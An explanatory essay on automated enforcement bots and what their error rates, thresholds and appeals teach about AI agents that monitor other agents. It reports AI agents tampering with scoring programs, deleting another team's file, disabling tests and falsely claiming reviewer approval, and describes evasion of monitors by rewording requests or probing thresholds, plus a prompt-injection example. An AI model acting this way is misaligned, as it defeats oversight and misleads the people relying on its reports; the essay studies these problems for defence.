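# What automated enforcement bots teach about AI agents that police other agents

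## How enforcement bots work, and how AI agents came to police other agents

An enforcement bot is software that detects suspected rule-breaking and acts on it without a person deciding each case. Websites have run such bots for up to two decades. They undo vandalism on Wikipedia, find copyrighted music and film in videos uploaded to YouTube, and remove rule-breaking posts from Facebook and Instagram. More recently, companies have begun giving similar work to AI agents, which are programs that use large language models to carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Some of these agents now watch other agents and can stop them.

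The older bots policed people, whose complaints, appeals and cheating left a long record of what went wrong. How much of that record applies to AI agents depends first on how the enforcement systems work.

### A reverted edit on Wikipedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and some people insert insults or nonsense. ClueBot NG, a bot run by two volunteers, checks new edits and reverts those that look like vandalism, restoring the earlier text. reframe[Tech], a German project on algorithms and society, describes one of its mistakes. A new user, Ariana, correctly added that the actor Ellie Kemper was voicing a role in the children's series *Sofia the First*, and ClueBot NG deleted the addition.

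Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, written by the bot's operators, explains the steps behind such a revert. Simple statistical filters first examine the words that an edit adds. One filter calculates a probability of vandalism from the number of constructive edits and vandal edits that have added each word before, and another does the same for pairs of words. A neural network, trained on a large set of edits already sorted by people, combines these results with many other statistics about the edit to produce a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a fixed threshold, the bot treats the edit as vandalism.

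Ariana's edit was short and full of names, lacked the usual Wikipedia formatting, and came from a new account. This process doesn't check any facts about Ellie Kemper.

The operators choose a false positive rate, the share of constructive edits they will let the bot revert. The software then calculates the threshold that catches the most vandalism within that limit, based on human-reviewed edits that were not used in training. A few rules spare some edits that score above the threshold. The bot doesn't revert users on a whitelist, or users with many edits and few warnings. It also reverts the same user on the same page only once a day, except on a short list of pages. The first two rules protect established editors, so the remaining mistakes presumably fall mostly on newcomers.

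ClueBot NG can take ten seconds or more to revert an edit. It posts a warning on the editor's talk page with a link for reporting an error, and the operators look into the reports. An editor who thinks the bot was wrong can also appeal with very little effort by making the edit again, which will usually stand because of the once-a-day rule. Human administrators decide on heavier sanctions. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) describes how, after egregious vandalism, ClueBot NG files a request on a page where administrators decide what to do about the account. Administrators can also switch off the bot by changing one page to "False".

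### Two ways to act against a video

Copyright enforcement online runs on two tracks. Suppose a home cook uploads a ten-minute video to YouTube with a hit song in the background.

On the legal track, called notice and takedown, the record company finds the video and sends YouTube a takedown notice. US law protects a host from damages for its users' infringements if, among other conditions, it removes material promptly after such a notice. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the notice must identify the song and the video, include a signature and contact details, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. YouTube takes the video down and tells the cook. She can reply with a counter-notice, and YouTube must then restore the video after ten to fourteen business days unless the company reports that it has sued her.

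The company declares under penalty of perjury only that it may act for the copyright owner, while the cook must declare under the same penalty that she believes the removal was a mistake. She must also give her name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. Either of them can be liable for damages if they knowingly make a false claim of infringement or wrongful removal.

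The second track, Content ID, needs no notice. Owners of large catalogues give YouTube reference files of their works, and the system scans each upload against them. When it finds a match, it places a claim on the video and applies the policy the owner chose beforehand. According to YouTube's *How Content ID works*, that policy can block the video, run advertisements on it to earn money for the owner (sometimes shared with the uploader), or only track its viewing figures, and it can differ by country. The cook's video would probably stay up and earn money for the record company. Content ID has long been the main track. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021) reported 722 million claims in half a year, over 99% of all copyright actions on the site.

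A Content ID claim usually affects only the video. A valid takedown request puts a "strike" on the uploader's account, and repeated takedowns can end in the loss of the account. If the cook disputes a claim, the dispute goes first to the company that made it, and YouTube does not mediate. The company has 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or send a takedown request; if it does nothing, the claim lapses. Disputing a claim can therefore leave the cook worse off than accepting it, and YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims* warns that a dispute without a valid reason may end in a strike.

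Content ID also cannot determine whether a match is an infringement, because a reference file holds no information about licences or fair use. The cook may have a licence. Her use may also count as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unauthorised copying for purposes such as criticism and teaching, depending on how much she took and how it affects the market for the work.

### A classifier on Instagram

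People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, more than thousands of reviewers could read, as their owner Meta (2023) points out. A moderation classifier, a model that scores posts or accounts for likely breaches of the rules, therefore checks them first. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes prediction and action as separate steps. One model estimates whether a post is, say, hate speech, and another system uses that estimate to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to human reviewers. Meta (2024) ranks the posts in the reviewers' queue by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. The reviewers' decisions then serve as training data for the classifiers.

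One removal reached the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. During a breast cancer campaign in Brazil, someone posted an Instagram image with eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. Meta's rules allow such pictures for medical and educational purposes, and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese, but a classifier that looked for nudity removed the post. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* reports that Meta then improved its detection of contextual signals, such as text inside images. In one 30-day period in 2023, the change helped send human reviewers about 2,500 more posts that the software would previously have removed.

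Repeated violations can also lead to posting restrictions and eventually the loss of an account, and the Board warns that fast automated decisions can cause violations to accumulate. Meta is now using more advanced AI in this work, but its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

### How to count the mistakes

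Each of the three systems measures how closely something matches known examples, whether past vandalism, a reference file, or pictures that broke the nudity rule. Every such system will flag some permitted things that resemble the examples and miss some forbidden things that don't. The table shows invented counts for 100,000 edits, assuming a bot that performs about as well as ClueBot NG's operators say theirs does at its usual setting.

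| | Vandalism | Constructive edits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot reverts | 2,000 | 95 | 2,095 |
| Bot leaves alone | 3,000 | 94,905 | 97,905 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all actions that are violations, here 5,000 of 100,000, or 5%. The catch rate, which statisticians call recall, is the share of violations that the bot detects, here 2,000 of 5,000, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of permitted actions that the bot wrongly treats as violations, here 95 of 95,000, or 0.1%. The wrong-action share is the share of the bot's actions that hit something permitted, here 95 of 2,095, or about 4.5%. Many publications instead report precision, the share of the bot's actions that hit violations, which here is about 95.5%.

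The false positive rate and the wrong-action share count the same 95 mistakes, but they differ by a factor of 45 because the first divides by all constructive edits and the second by all reverts. A well-behaved editor can use the false positive rate to judge how likely the bot is to revert any one edit, while an administrator looking at a revert needs the wrong-action share to judge how likely it is to be wrong. The wrong-action share also depends on how common vandalism is. If only 500 of the 100,000 edits were vandalism, the same bot would make about 200 correct reverts and 100 wrong ones, so a third of its reverts would be mistakes even though its false positive rate was still 0.1%.

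People often confuse these measures, and a company can choose whichever makes it look best. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that about one removal in ten was wrong, and that fewer than one in a thousand of all posts was wrongly removed in the same quarter. Meta's *Precision* (2025) makes a mistake in its worked example, which says that a precision of 98% to 99% means 9,800 to 9,900 of 10,000 removed posts were "incorrectly identified as violating", when the arithmetic requires "correctly". Another measure, the overturn rate, is the share of appealed or disputed decisions that are reversed, so it leaves out every mistake that nobody contested.

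Raising the threshold usually lowers both the false positive rate and the catch rate, and the right setting depends on whether people check the results. *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017), on Wikipedia's sister database, calls for a precision of 90% to 99% where a bot reverts edits by itself. With human review, it allows a much lower precision in exchange for a high catch rate, since a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm.

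### Agents that watch agents

A policing agent is an AI agent that monitors other AI agents and can flag, block or sanction them. The research firm Gartner, which sells advice on the subject, calls them "guardian agents" and describes them as able to redirect or block other systems' actions (Gartner, 2025). They are also called "counter-agents".

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) describes one detailed design. In its example, three agents plan a trip over a shared channel. One drafts the itinerary, one looks up routes and prices, and one offers things to book. If the booking agent posts a message with a hidden instruction to reveal the traveller's personal data, known as a prompt injection, it can affect every agent that reads the channel. A "sentinel" that monitors the traffic can flag the message, strip out the harmful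 part, block the whole message or pass it to a person. A separate coordinator handles the sender and can revoke its access or quarantine it by removing it from the conversation. Meta similarly separates the model that predicts from the system that acts.

If every message has to pass through the sentinel, it can stop harm before it spreads, but it slows the whole system down. If it only monitors messages, it causes no delay but can raise the alarm only after delivery. On Gosmar and Dahl's test laptop, checking a message took well under a millisecond with simple rules and several seconds with a language model. ClueBot NG can act after the fact because a revert restores the page exactly. A payment or a deleted database may be impossible to restore, which gives operators a reason to block actions in advance, even though this stops some legitimate work before anyone has looked at it.

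Operators want policing agents mainly because people cannot keep up with the work of oversight. Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* argues that there will soon be too much AI for the available humans to oversee. Gartner has a market to promote, but the AI company Anthropic reports a related problem with its own coding agent, Claude Code. The agent used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users who have seen enough requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. By the time Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier was checking each of the agent's actions on most plans and blocking those that looked destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

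### What changes when the offender is an agent

Thresholds and denominators work the same way for people and AI agents, but sanctions don't. A ban hurts a person who has one reputation and years of work in an account. An operator can copy an agent, restart it or give it a new account, so blocking one account does little to stop it. Wikipedia's editors ran into this problem in March 2026, when they blocked an account run by an AI agent. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent then posted complaints on a blog and on a social network for AI agents. An editor had first silenced it with a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in the underlying model. The same string later failed, and editors found signs that the operator had changed the code in between.

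Memory is another difference. ClueBot NG's warnings can work only on someone who reads them, remembers them and wants to avoid another. An agent that starts each task afresh has no record of its last sanction unless its operator stored one, so deterrence has to reach the operator. An advantage is that an operator who responds can correct every copy of the agent at once.

When YouTube wrongly blocks a video, the uploader loses an audience or an income, but when a policing agent wrongly blocks another agent, the loss falls on the blocked agent's owner and perhaps on customers who were relying on the task. If the agent can retry the task, the loss may be trivial and a fairly high false positive rate tolerable, but this isn't true of an urgent payment. Holding the owner responsible requires knowing who the owner is. The agent on Wikipedia volunteered a name for its operator, but the editors had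 no simple way to check it.

Appeals also become harder to interpret. Operators of the older bots learn of many errors because annoyed people report them. A blocked coding agent often finds another route to its goal, so a wrong block may produce no complaint. The agent on Wikipedia, by contrast, wrote a formal grievance against a human editor, citing the site's rules on civility and harassment, and could have written a hundred more with almost no effort. The number of complaints from agents may therefore be a poor measure of how often the policing agent is wrong.

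Unlike ClueBot NG's word counts, a policing agent that uses a language model can be swayed by instructions in the text it inspects. But its operator can often record every message and intervention. The operator can often also rerun the same agents on the same task with a different threshold, which nobody could do with Wikipedia's editors.

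## What theory predicts about error rates, thresholds and incentives

For a bot like ClueBot NG, with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a catch rate of 40%, the wrong-action share rises as violations become rarer. A short formula shows by how much. Call the base rate b, the catch rate r and the false positive rate f. Out of everything it checks, the bot correctly acts on a share r × b and wrongly acts on a share f × (1 − b). The wrong-action share is therefore

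f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + rb]

For PAN's *Wikipedia Vandalism Detection 2010* (2010), a contest between vandalism-detection programs, people reviewed 32,452 edits and labelled 2,391 (7.4%) as vandalism. The table applies the formula to 100,000 actions at that base rate and three lower ones.

| Base rate | Violations | Correct actions by the bot | Wrong actions by the bot | Wrong-action share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
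| 7.4% | 7,400 | 2,960 | 93 | 3% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 400 | 99 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 40 | 100 | 71% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 4 | 100 | 96% |

The bot makes about 100 mistakes in every row because nearly all the actions are permitted, but the number of violations left to catch falls. Once violations are down to about one action in 400, half of the bot's interventions are wrong.

Raising the catch rate does little to reduce the share of a bot's actions that are wrong. At a base rate of 0.1%, even if the bot caught every violation, half of its actions would still be wrong. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01%, with the catch rate still at 40%, would reduce that share to 20%.

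Computer security researchers encountered this problem early. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, about twenty of them left by intruders. If a detector flagged all twenty and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. Catching only 70% of the intruders' records would lower that share slightly, to 58%. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would then care when the alarm went off.

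One solution is to wait for more evidence before acting. An action that breaks the rules is 400 times as likely to set off the bot in the table as a permitted one (40% against 0.1%). If one agent in 1,000 breaks the rules in everything it does, a single alarm raises the probability that an agent is a rule-breaker from 0.1% to 29%, and a second alarm about the same agent raises it above 99% if the two alarms are independent. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses a related policy of waiting before responding, for systems in which few users are hackers. A rule-breaker can do more harm during the wait, so waiting is more suitable for policing spam than wire transfers.

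### Base rates among AI agents

Some AI agents break rules far more often than others. The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on the tasks it sets them, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) gives an average over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

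If the bot in the table policed these runs, treating each run as one action, about 24% of its interventions against Astra would be wrong, but the same bot would be wrong in only 0.15% of those against Gemini 3.8 Flash. A vendor that measured its policing agent on Gemini 3.8 Flash could advertise near-perfect precision, and a customer running Astra would see a much larger share of wrong interventions.

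But researchers designed these tests to find out whether agents would cheat, so the results don't show how often the same models misbehave in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) comes closer, using a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions against a written rubric. In a public collection of sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent weakening the checks on its own work without permission. In sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, the figure was 0.0%. Since the judge flagged almost nothing in the Transluce sessions, false positives probably don't explain the 1.9%. But the two sets of sessions involved different users and models, and Zhang cautions against comparing models on this data.

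The monitors that produce such figures also miss some cases. The British government's AI Security Institute used a language model to look for cheating in its evaluations, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds for that reason.

The violation rate also depends on the unit counted. Gray Swan counts runs, while a policing agent may check every action within a run. If each run has 200 actions and a cheating agent breaks the rules in one of them, a rate of 0.8% of runs becomes 0.004% of actions, and the share of the bot's enforcement actions that are wrong rises to 98%.

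Base rates also change. A policing agent that deters violations leaves fewer to catch, so the share of its actions that are wrong rises even though it has become no worse at its job. The same rise happens immediately when an operator replaces a model that often cheats with one that rarely does.

A change in the base rate also distorts the probabilities that a classifier reports. Suppose a classifier was trained on data in which 7.4% of actions were violations, and it rates a new action as 90% likely to be one. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a correction formula that is equivalent to multiplying the odds by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones. If only 0.1% of actions are now violations, the odds change from 9 to 1 in favour to about 9 to 1 against, and the probability falls to about 10%. The formula assumes that the proportions of violations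 and permitted actions have changed but the characteristics of each have not.

### How sure a bot should be before it acts

A wrong-action share of 71% sounds indefensible, but whether it is depends on what the mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that an action is a violation, C_FP the cost of acting against something permitted, and C_FN the cost of missing a violation. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it does damage only if the action was permitted. Leaving the action alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice only if

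p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This is the simplest case of the threshold Elkan derives, in which correct decisions cost nothing. Suppose a policing agent can halt another agent's task, a wrongful halt costs $60 in lost work, and a missed violation costs $40. The policing agent should halt the task only if a violation is more than 60% likely. If a missed violation would instead delete a customer database and cost $60,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Most halts near that threshold would be mistakes, but the operator should still want the agent to make them. The bot that is wrong 71% of the time still does more good than harm if a miss costs more than two and a half times as much as a wrongful action.

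A single threshold for all actions is therefore hard to justify. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve card payments. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, while refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if fraud is more than about 40% likely, and a $10,000 payment if fraud is more than about 2% likely.

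Making mistakes easy to reverse lowers the threshold for enforcement because wrongful actions then cost less. In the example of the halt that costs $60, suppose the owner can restart the task for $2. If owners do this after 95% of wrongful halts, the average wrongful halt costs $4.90 and the threshold drops from 60% to 11%. If they do it after only half, the average is $31 and the threshold is still 44%. An appeal button that few people use therefore doesn't justify much extra enforcement. When the violation itself is easy to reverse, the threshold rises because missing it costs less.

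**Human review.** An operator can also pay someone to review a case before anything happens. *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann and Zhang, 2023) includes this option in a model of a website operator who knows only the probability that each item is harmful. Review is worth its cost only for probabilities in the middle of the range, where the result could change the decision. If a review costs $8 and is always right, the operator in the example should leave alone anything with less than a 20% chance of being harmful, halt anything above about 87%, and send the rest to a reviewer. Once a review costs more than $24, no cases are worth reviewing. With the $2 restart that nearly everyone uses, that limit falls to about $4.40, so a good way to undo halts can replace most advance review.

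The cost rule concerns the least certain action a bot takes, while precision describes the average one, so precision can mislead anyone who applies the rule. Wikimedia's *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"* (2017) gives figures for a model that flags damaging edits. At one threshold, the model flags 19% of all edits, and 15% of those are damaging. At a lower threshold, it flags 23%, and 13% of those are damaging. Precision falls by only two percentage points, but only about 5% of the extra edits are damaging, and the decision to lower the threshold should be based on that 5%.

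The other mistake is to treat the model's score as a probability. Wikimedia warns that a score of 95.5% does not mean a 95.5% chance of damage, and in its example a threshold of 9% catches 90% of damaging edits. An operator has to compare scores with known outcomes before the formula is useful.

### Small errors over a long task

A Wikipedia editor may make one edit and leave, but an AI agent working on a software project may take hundreds of actions in a row, and a policing agent may check them all. If each check has a 0.1% chance of wrongly stopping a permitted action, and the errors are independent, an agent that takes 500 permitted actions has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999^500) of being wrongly stopped at least once. If ten agents each take 500 permitted actions on one project, the chance of at least one wrongful stop is over 99%. Keeping the risk for a single 500-action task below 5%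 would require a false positive rate below about one in 9,700.

The chance of catching an agent also grows with each violation. If each violation has a 40% chance of being caught, an agent that breaks the rules five times has a 92% chance of being caught at least once. But an agent that needs only one forbidden action, such as sending a password to a stranger, still goes undetected 60% of the time.

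Real errors are rarely independent. After misjudging Ariana's edit, ClueBot NG would probably misjudge similar ones. In the extreme case, a policing agent with an average false positive rate of 0.1% could block every action in one task out of 1,000 and none in the others. Far fewer than 39% of tasks would then have an action blocked, but retrying wouldn't help the task that did. If many copies of an agent do the same kind of work, the same error may stop all of them at once and cause an outage for the operator.

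Adding a second monitor also helps less when its errors are correlated with the first one's. Suppose two monitors each have a 0.1% false positive rate and a 40% catch rate. If their errors are independent and both must agree to block an action, the false positive rate falls to one in a million and the catch rate to 16%. If either can block alone, the catch rate rises to 64% and the false positive rate to about 0.2%. If the two always make the same mistakes, perhaps because both run on the same model, the second changes nothing in either arrangement. An average false positive rate doesn't show how errors are correlated, so an operator needs to know the rate for each kind of task and how often the second monitor repeats the first one's mistakes.

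### Who pays for which mistake

The cost rule assumes that whoever sets the threshold cares about both kinds of error. Online hosts often don't, and in Grimmelmann's model this leads them to remove posts that are worth keeping. Suppose a post is worth $60 to society, including $5 in advertising revenue for the host, and does $100 of harm if it is unlawful. For society, the post is worth keeping as long as the chance that it is unlawful is below 60%. A host that must pay for all the harm will remove it once that chance passes 5%, because the other $55 of benefit goes to the author and readers. The host therefore removes every such post whose chance of being unlawful is between 5% and 60%, even though keeping these posts would do more good than harm on average.

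Making the host liable only after a complaint leaves the checking to the complainant, so it works only if complainants do check. American takedown rules penalise only knowing falsehoods, so a company can send notices with little investigation. If it complains about every post, its notices no longer help the host tell lawful posts from unlawful ones, and the host faces the same liability as it would without the complaint requirement.

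Critics of this argument point out that protecting hosts from liability also has drawbacks. In the same example, a host that never pays for harm will keep any post that earns it money, however likely the post is to be unlawful. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue in *Foundations for Platform Liability* that economics does not support a broad shield for platforms and in many settings supports more liability. On this view, the problem is the size of the penalty for missing an unlawful post, which is adjustable. Charging the host about $8 per unlawful post instead of $100 would lead it to set its removal threshold at 60%, the level that is best for society.

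De Chiara, Manna and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of Online Copyright*, propose something close to this. In their model, a platform decides how much to spend on its copyright filter, and a rights holder then decides how carefully to check for infringement. Current law leads the platform to spend too little on the filter and rely on notices. The proposal would charge the platform for each infringement detected, whether or not it had complied with a notice, and would base the charge on both the content's value to users and the harm to the rights holder. The rights holder would pay a penalty whenever a court upheld the platform's refusal to remove content.

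This is a good answer in principle, but a regulator would need a lot of information, including roughly what posts are worth to strangers. The penalty for bad notices also applies only after a platform has refused one and a court has upheld the refusal, so it does nothing directly about the notices that platforms obey.

For policing agents, the incentive to avoid wrongful stops depends largely on who owns the agents being policed. A company that runs both the policing agent and the agents it watches is harmed by wrongful stops as well as misses, so it has reason to balance them. When the policed agents belong to someone else, as on a marketplace where many firms' agents trade, the harm from wrongful stops falls mainly on their owners. The same imbalance can arise inside a single company if the security team takes the blame for every breach but not for lost work.

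### When the policed adapt

The arithmetic so far treats the bot's false positive rate and catch rate as fixed, but they also depend on how people and agents respond to the bot. Computer scientists study these responses under the name strategic classification. In the basic model, an operator announces a rule to everyone subject to it, and each of them changes whatever the rule measures if the benefit of passing outweighs the drawbacks of changing.

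In a hypothetical case, a bot scores actions from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.8. Getting through is worth $5 to a rule-breaker, and each 0.1 reduction in the score costs $2, for example to disguise the action. Rule-breakers can afford to lower their scores by up to 0.25, enough to bring even an action that scores 1 below 0.8. The catch rate falls to zero, although the bot would still look excellent if tested on last year's data.

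An operator who anticipates this can lower the threshold to 0.55, which no one who starts above 0.8 can reach. But the lower threshold also harms honest users. Someone whose permitted action scores 0.7 must now spend $3 to look innocent, and a newcomer who doesn't know the rule gets blocked.

AI agents make the problem worse because they can easily disguise a request by repeatedly rewording it or splitting it into pieces. Some already appear to work around checks. In Zhang's coding sessions, agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, and some reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it. People can exploit a monitor's weaknesses too. Axelsson mentions old security lore that the best time to get past a burglar alarm is during the day, when false alarms have made the guards careless.

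But agents sometimes adapt to a rule by behaving better. The basic model assumes that an agent can pass without doing so, but whether it can depends on what the rule measures. If a policing agent reads another agent's description of its plan, rewording the description may be enough to pass. If it checks that a backup exists before it allows a deletion, the easiest way to pass is to make the backup, which is what the operator wanted. Rules like this can be public, and honest agents lose nothing by learning them.

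Such rules cover only the harms that someone anticipated, and an agent may still reach a forbidden result through steps that are each permitted. Operators are then tempted to keep the remaining rules secret, but secrecy only briefly delays an agent that can make many attempts. If the agent can vary its score smoothly, it needs only ten trials to locate a fixed threshold to within a thousandth of the score's range. Limiting the number of trials helps only if the operator can tell which accounts belong to the same owner.

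## Error and appeal figures published by operators

The formulas give accurate results only if the operator enters accurate error rates. ClueBot NG's operators tested the bot on a random sample of edits, each reviewed by at least two people, which gave them a false positive rate and a catch rate. Larger companies publish less complete figures. YouTube reports how often uploaders dispute copyright claims and how often they win, and Meta reports what share of its removals were correct. None of these figures measures how many violations the system missed.

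### ClueBot NG does less than it used to

According to Wikipedia's page on ClueBot NG, the bot catches about 40% of vandalism at its present setting, which allows a false positive rate of 0.1%, and caught about 55% at an older setting, which allowed 0.25%. If 5% of edits are vandalism, the older setting would catch 750 more vandal edits in every 100,000 edits and revert about 140 more constructive ones. About 16% of those extra reverts would be mistakes, compared with 4.5% of all reverts at the present setting.

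Both false positive rates are probably higher than the actual rates, because the operators calculated them before applying the rules that stop the bot from reverting some edits. The bot's logs for two days in August 2023 list 363 edits that it tried or considered reverting. It reverted 273, other users got to 28 first, and the rules stopped it from reverting 62, mostly because it had already reverted the same user.

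Those logs come from *What is the monthly edit rate of ClueBot NG?*, a discussion Samwalton9-WMF (2023) started on behalf of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia. The bot averaged 1,500 to 2,500 reverts a day from 2010 to early 2013, but only 150 to 250 from 2019 to mid-2020. After a partial recovery, the rate fell to 65 a day in August 2022 and had risen to 150 to 200 by June 2023.

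The bot's maintainer, Damian Zaremba, replied that neither the settings nor the model had changed, which counts against a stricter threshold as the explanation. Technical trouble may account for part of the drop in 2022, when the bot moved to a server system with tight limits on computing power. One of its processes had restarted 17,751 times in 96 days. Samwalton9-WMF also suggested that edits might have improved, or that other tools, such as filters and page protection, were dealing with more of the abuse.

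If less vandalism was reaching the bot, then by the base-rate formula a larger share of its reverts should have been wrong. Yet people undid about 16% of its reverts in the early years and only about 8% in June 2023, and Zaremba could not explain why. The formula may still be right, because an undone revert is a poor sign of a mistake. Wikimedia found that users undo about 10% of reverts by anti-vandalism bots on average, and noted that some of those users may be the vandals.

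Error reports are even harder to interpret. Zaremba's count includes reports that reviewers had rejected or not yet read. It reached 13,917 in July 2020, when the bot made only about 15,000 reverts, so most of those reports presumably did not identify real mistakes.

### Why one threshold did not suit every Wikipedia

In 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation began comparing volunteers' bots with Automoderator, its own software for reverting bad edits. Wikimedia's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* counted only reverts that a third party later undid, to exclude vandals who restore their own edits. On Simple English Wikipedia, third parties undid 6.2% of the existing bot's reverts in the last week of January. On Romanian Wikipedia the figure was 1.7%. Wikimedia calls this a false positive rate, but it is a percentage of the bot's reverts, so it is closer to the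 share of reverts that were wrong.

The difference between the two wikis may be due to chance. Automoderator would have made about 580 reverts on Simple English Wikipedia that week. The existing bot had already made 28 of these (4.8%), which were 87.5% of its own reverts, so it made only about 32 in total. Its 6.2% error rate therefore represents two mistakes, which is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere between about 1% and 21%.

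The comparison revealed a clearer problem with Automoderator, whose model scores each edit from 0 to 1 for the risk that someone will revert it. Wikimedia had used data from Indonesian Wikipedia to choose a threshold of 0.87, where it expected an error rate of about 1%. At that threshold, Automoderator would have reverted 580 of the 4,508 edits examined on Simple English Wikipedia, or 13%. People and bots together had reverted only 509 for any reason. Even if Automoderator had caught all 509, about 12% of its reverts would have undone edits that everyone else had left alone. Wikimedia's staff doubted that editors had missed so many bad edits and concluded that the threshold was probably wrong for that wiki.

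The same score can mean different things on different wikis. Wikimedia's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* reports the threshold at which a model would flag about 15% of the edits that nobody reverted. The table gives four of the results, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Wikipedia | Threshold | Edits that someone reverted | Share of reverted edits flagged | Share of flags on edits nobody reverted |
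|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 0.26 | 0.2% | 80% | 99% |
| Lithuanian | 0.35 | 4.5% | 97% | 77% |
| German | 0.56 | 4.0% | 80% | 82% |
| Malay | 0.94 | 7.6% | 30% | 86% |

Wikimedia wanted these thresholds for a dashboard on which people review suspicious edits, so it could accept many false alarms. But an operator who copied the Urdu threshold to Malay Wikipedia would still flag many more good edits than intended. Even with the right threshold for each wiki, the model catches only 30% of reverted edits on Malay Wikipedia, because it gives high scores to so many ordinary edits there. On Lithuanian Wikipedia it catches nearly all of them at the same false positive rate. The table also counts every unreverted edit as good, which makes the model look worse on wikis where vandalism goes unnoticed.

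Ukrainian Wikipedia turned Automoderator off after reviewing its false positive rate, according to Wikimedia's *Announce multilingual revert risk model for Automoderator at wikis already using Automoderator*. The wiki had been using a "language-agnostic" model, which Wikimedia applied to all languages. Wikimedia expects a newer, multilingual model to revert more bad edits with fewer mistakes, but its performance varies more between languages, so administrators who choose it set the exact threshold themselves. Wikimedia advises them to start with a high threshold, such as 0.99, and lower it as they check the results.

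The developer of a bot on Russian Wikipedia also gave up automatic reverts because of false positives. The bot had made 120,000 reverts between 2017 and 2024, according to The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper. It now posts suspicious edits to a chat server for people to review. A policing agent that meets a new group of agents could similarly start by only flagging suspicious actions for people, until its operator knows how often the flags are wrong.

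Error reporting works only if someone is there to check. Wikimedia's *Deploy Automoderator on 7 small Wikipedias* describes a trial for sites that have no administrators of their own. About 95% of Automoderator's reverts affect unregistered users, who may not know how to complain, and a volunteer warned that nobody would notice error reports left on such small sites. The planners decided to collect the reports on a central site instead. They also chose wikis with relatively many active editors, so that someone would be more likely to spot a problem.

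### What Meta's precision leaves out

Meta published worldwide precision figures for the first time in its report on the third quarter of 2025. Social Media Today quotes them as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, puts false positives at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Together, these errors amount to more than half a million a day, but less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people posted in the quarter.

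A figure such as "less than 0.1%" can also hide large changes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the company's rate of mistakes in the last quarter of 2025 as consistent, except that the number of false positives rose by more than 100%. If the total for both platforms had doubled from 53 million to 106 million, it would still have been below 0.1% of all posts.

A company can raise its precision by acting only in the clearest cases, but this leaves more violations online. Meta loosened its policies in January 2025 and attributes its recent reduction in mistakes partly to "more targeted deployment of automated systems". Precision alone is not enough to judge whether the reduction in mistakes was worth the violations that stayed up as a result.

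Precision also gives every mistake the same weight. In autumn 2026, Meta's platforms restricted the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. Blocking a candidate shortly before an election does far more damage than deleting a holiday photograph, but each counts as one false positive. For the same reason, an operator of a policing agent would need to report wrongly blocked payments separately from wrongly blocked file searches.

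For each of its policies, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* lists how much content people appealed and how much Meta restored. Dividing restorations by appeals does not give the overturn rate, because Meta also restores posts when it finds a mistake itself or when circumstances change. Large platforms such as TikTok have to submit a record of each removal to the European Union's public database of moderation decisions, whether or not anyone contests the removal. But the platforms write these records themselves, and the records don't show whether the removals were right.

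### Five billion takedown requests

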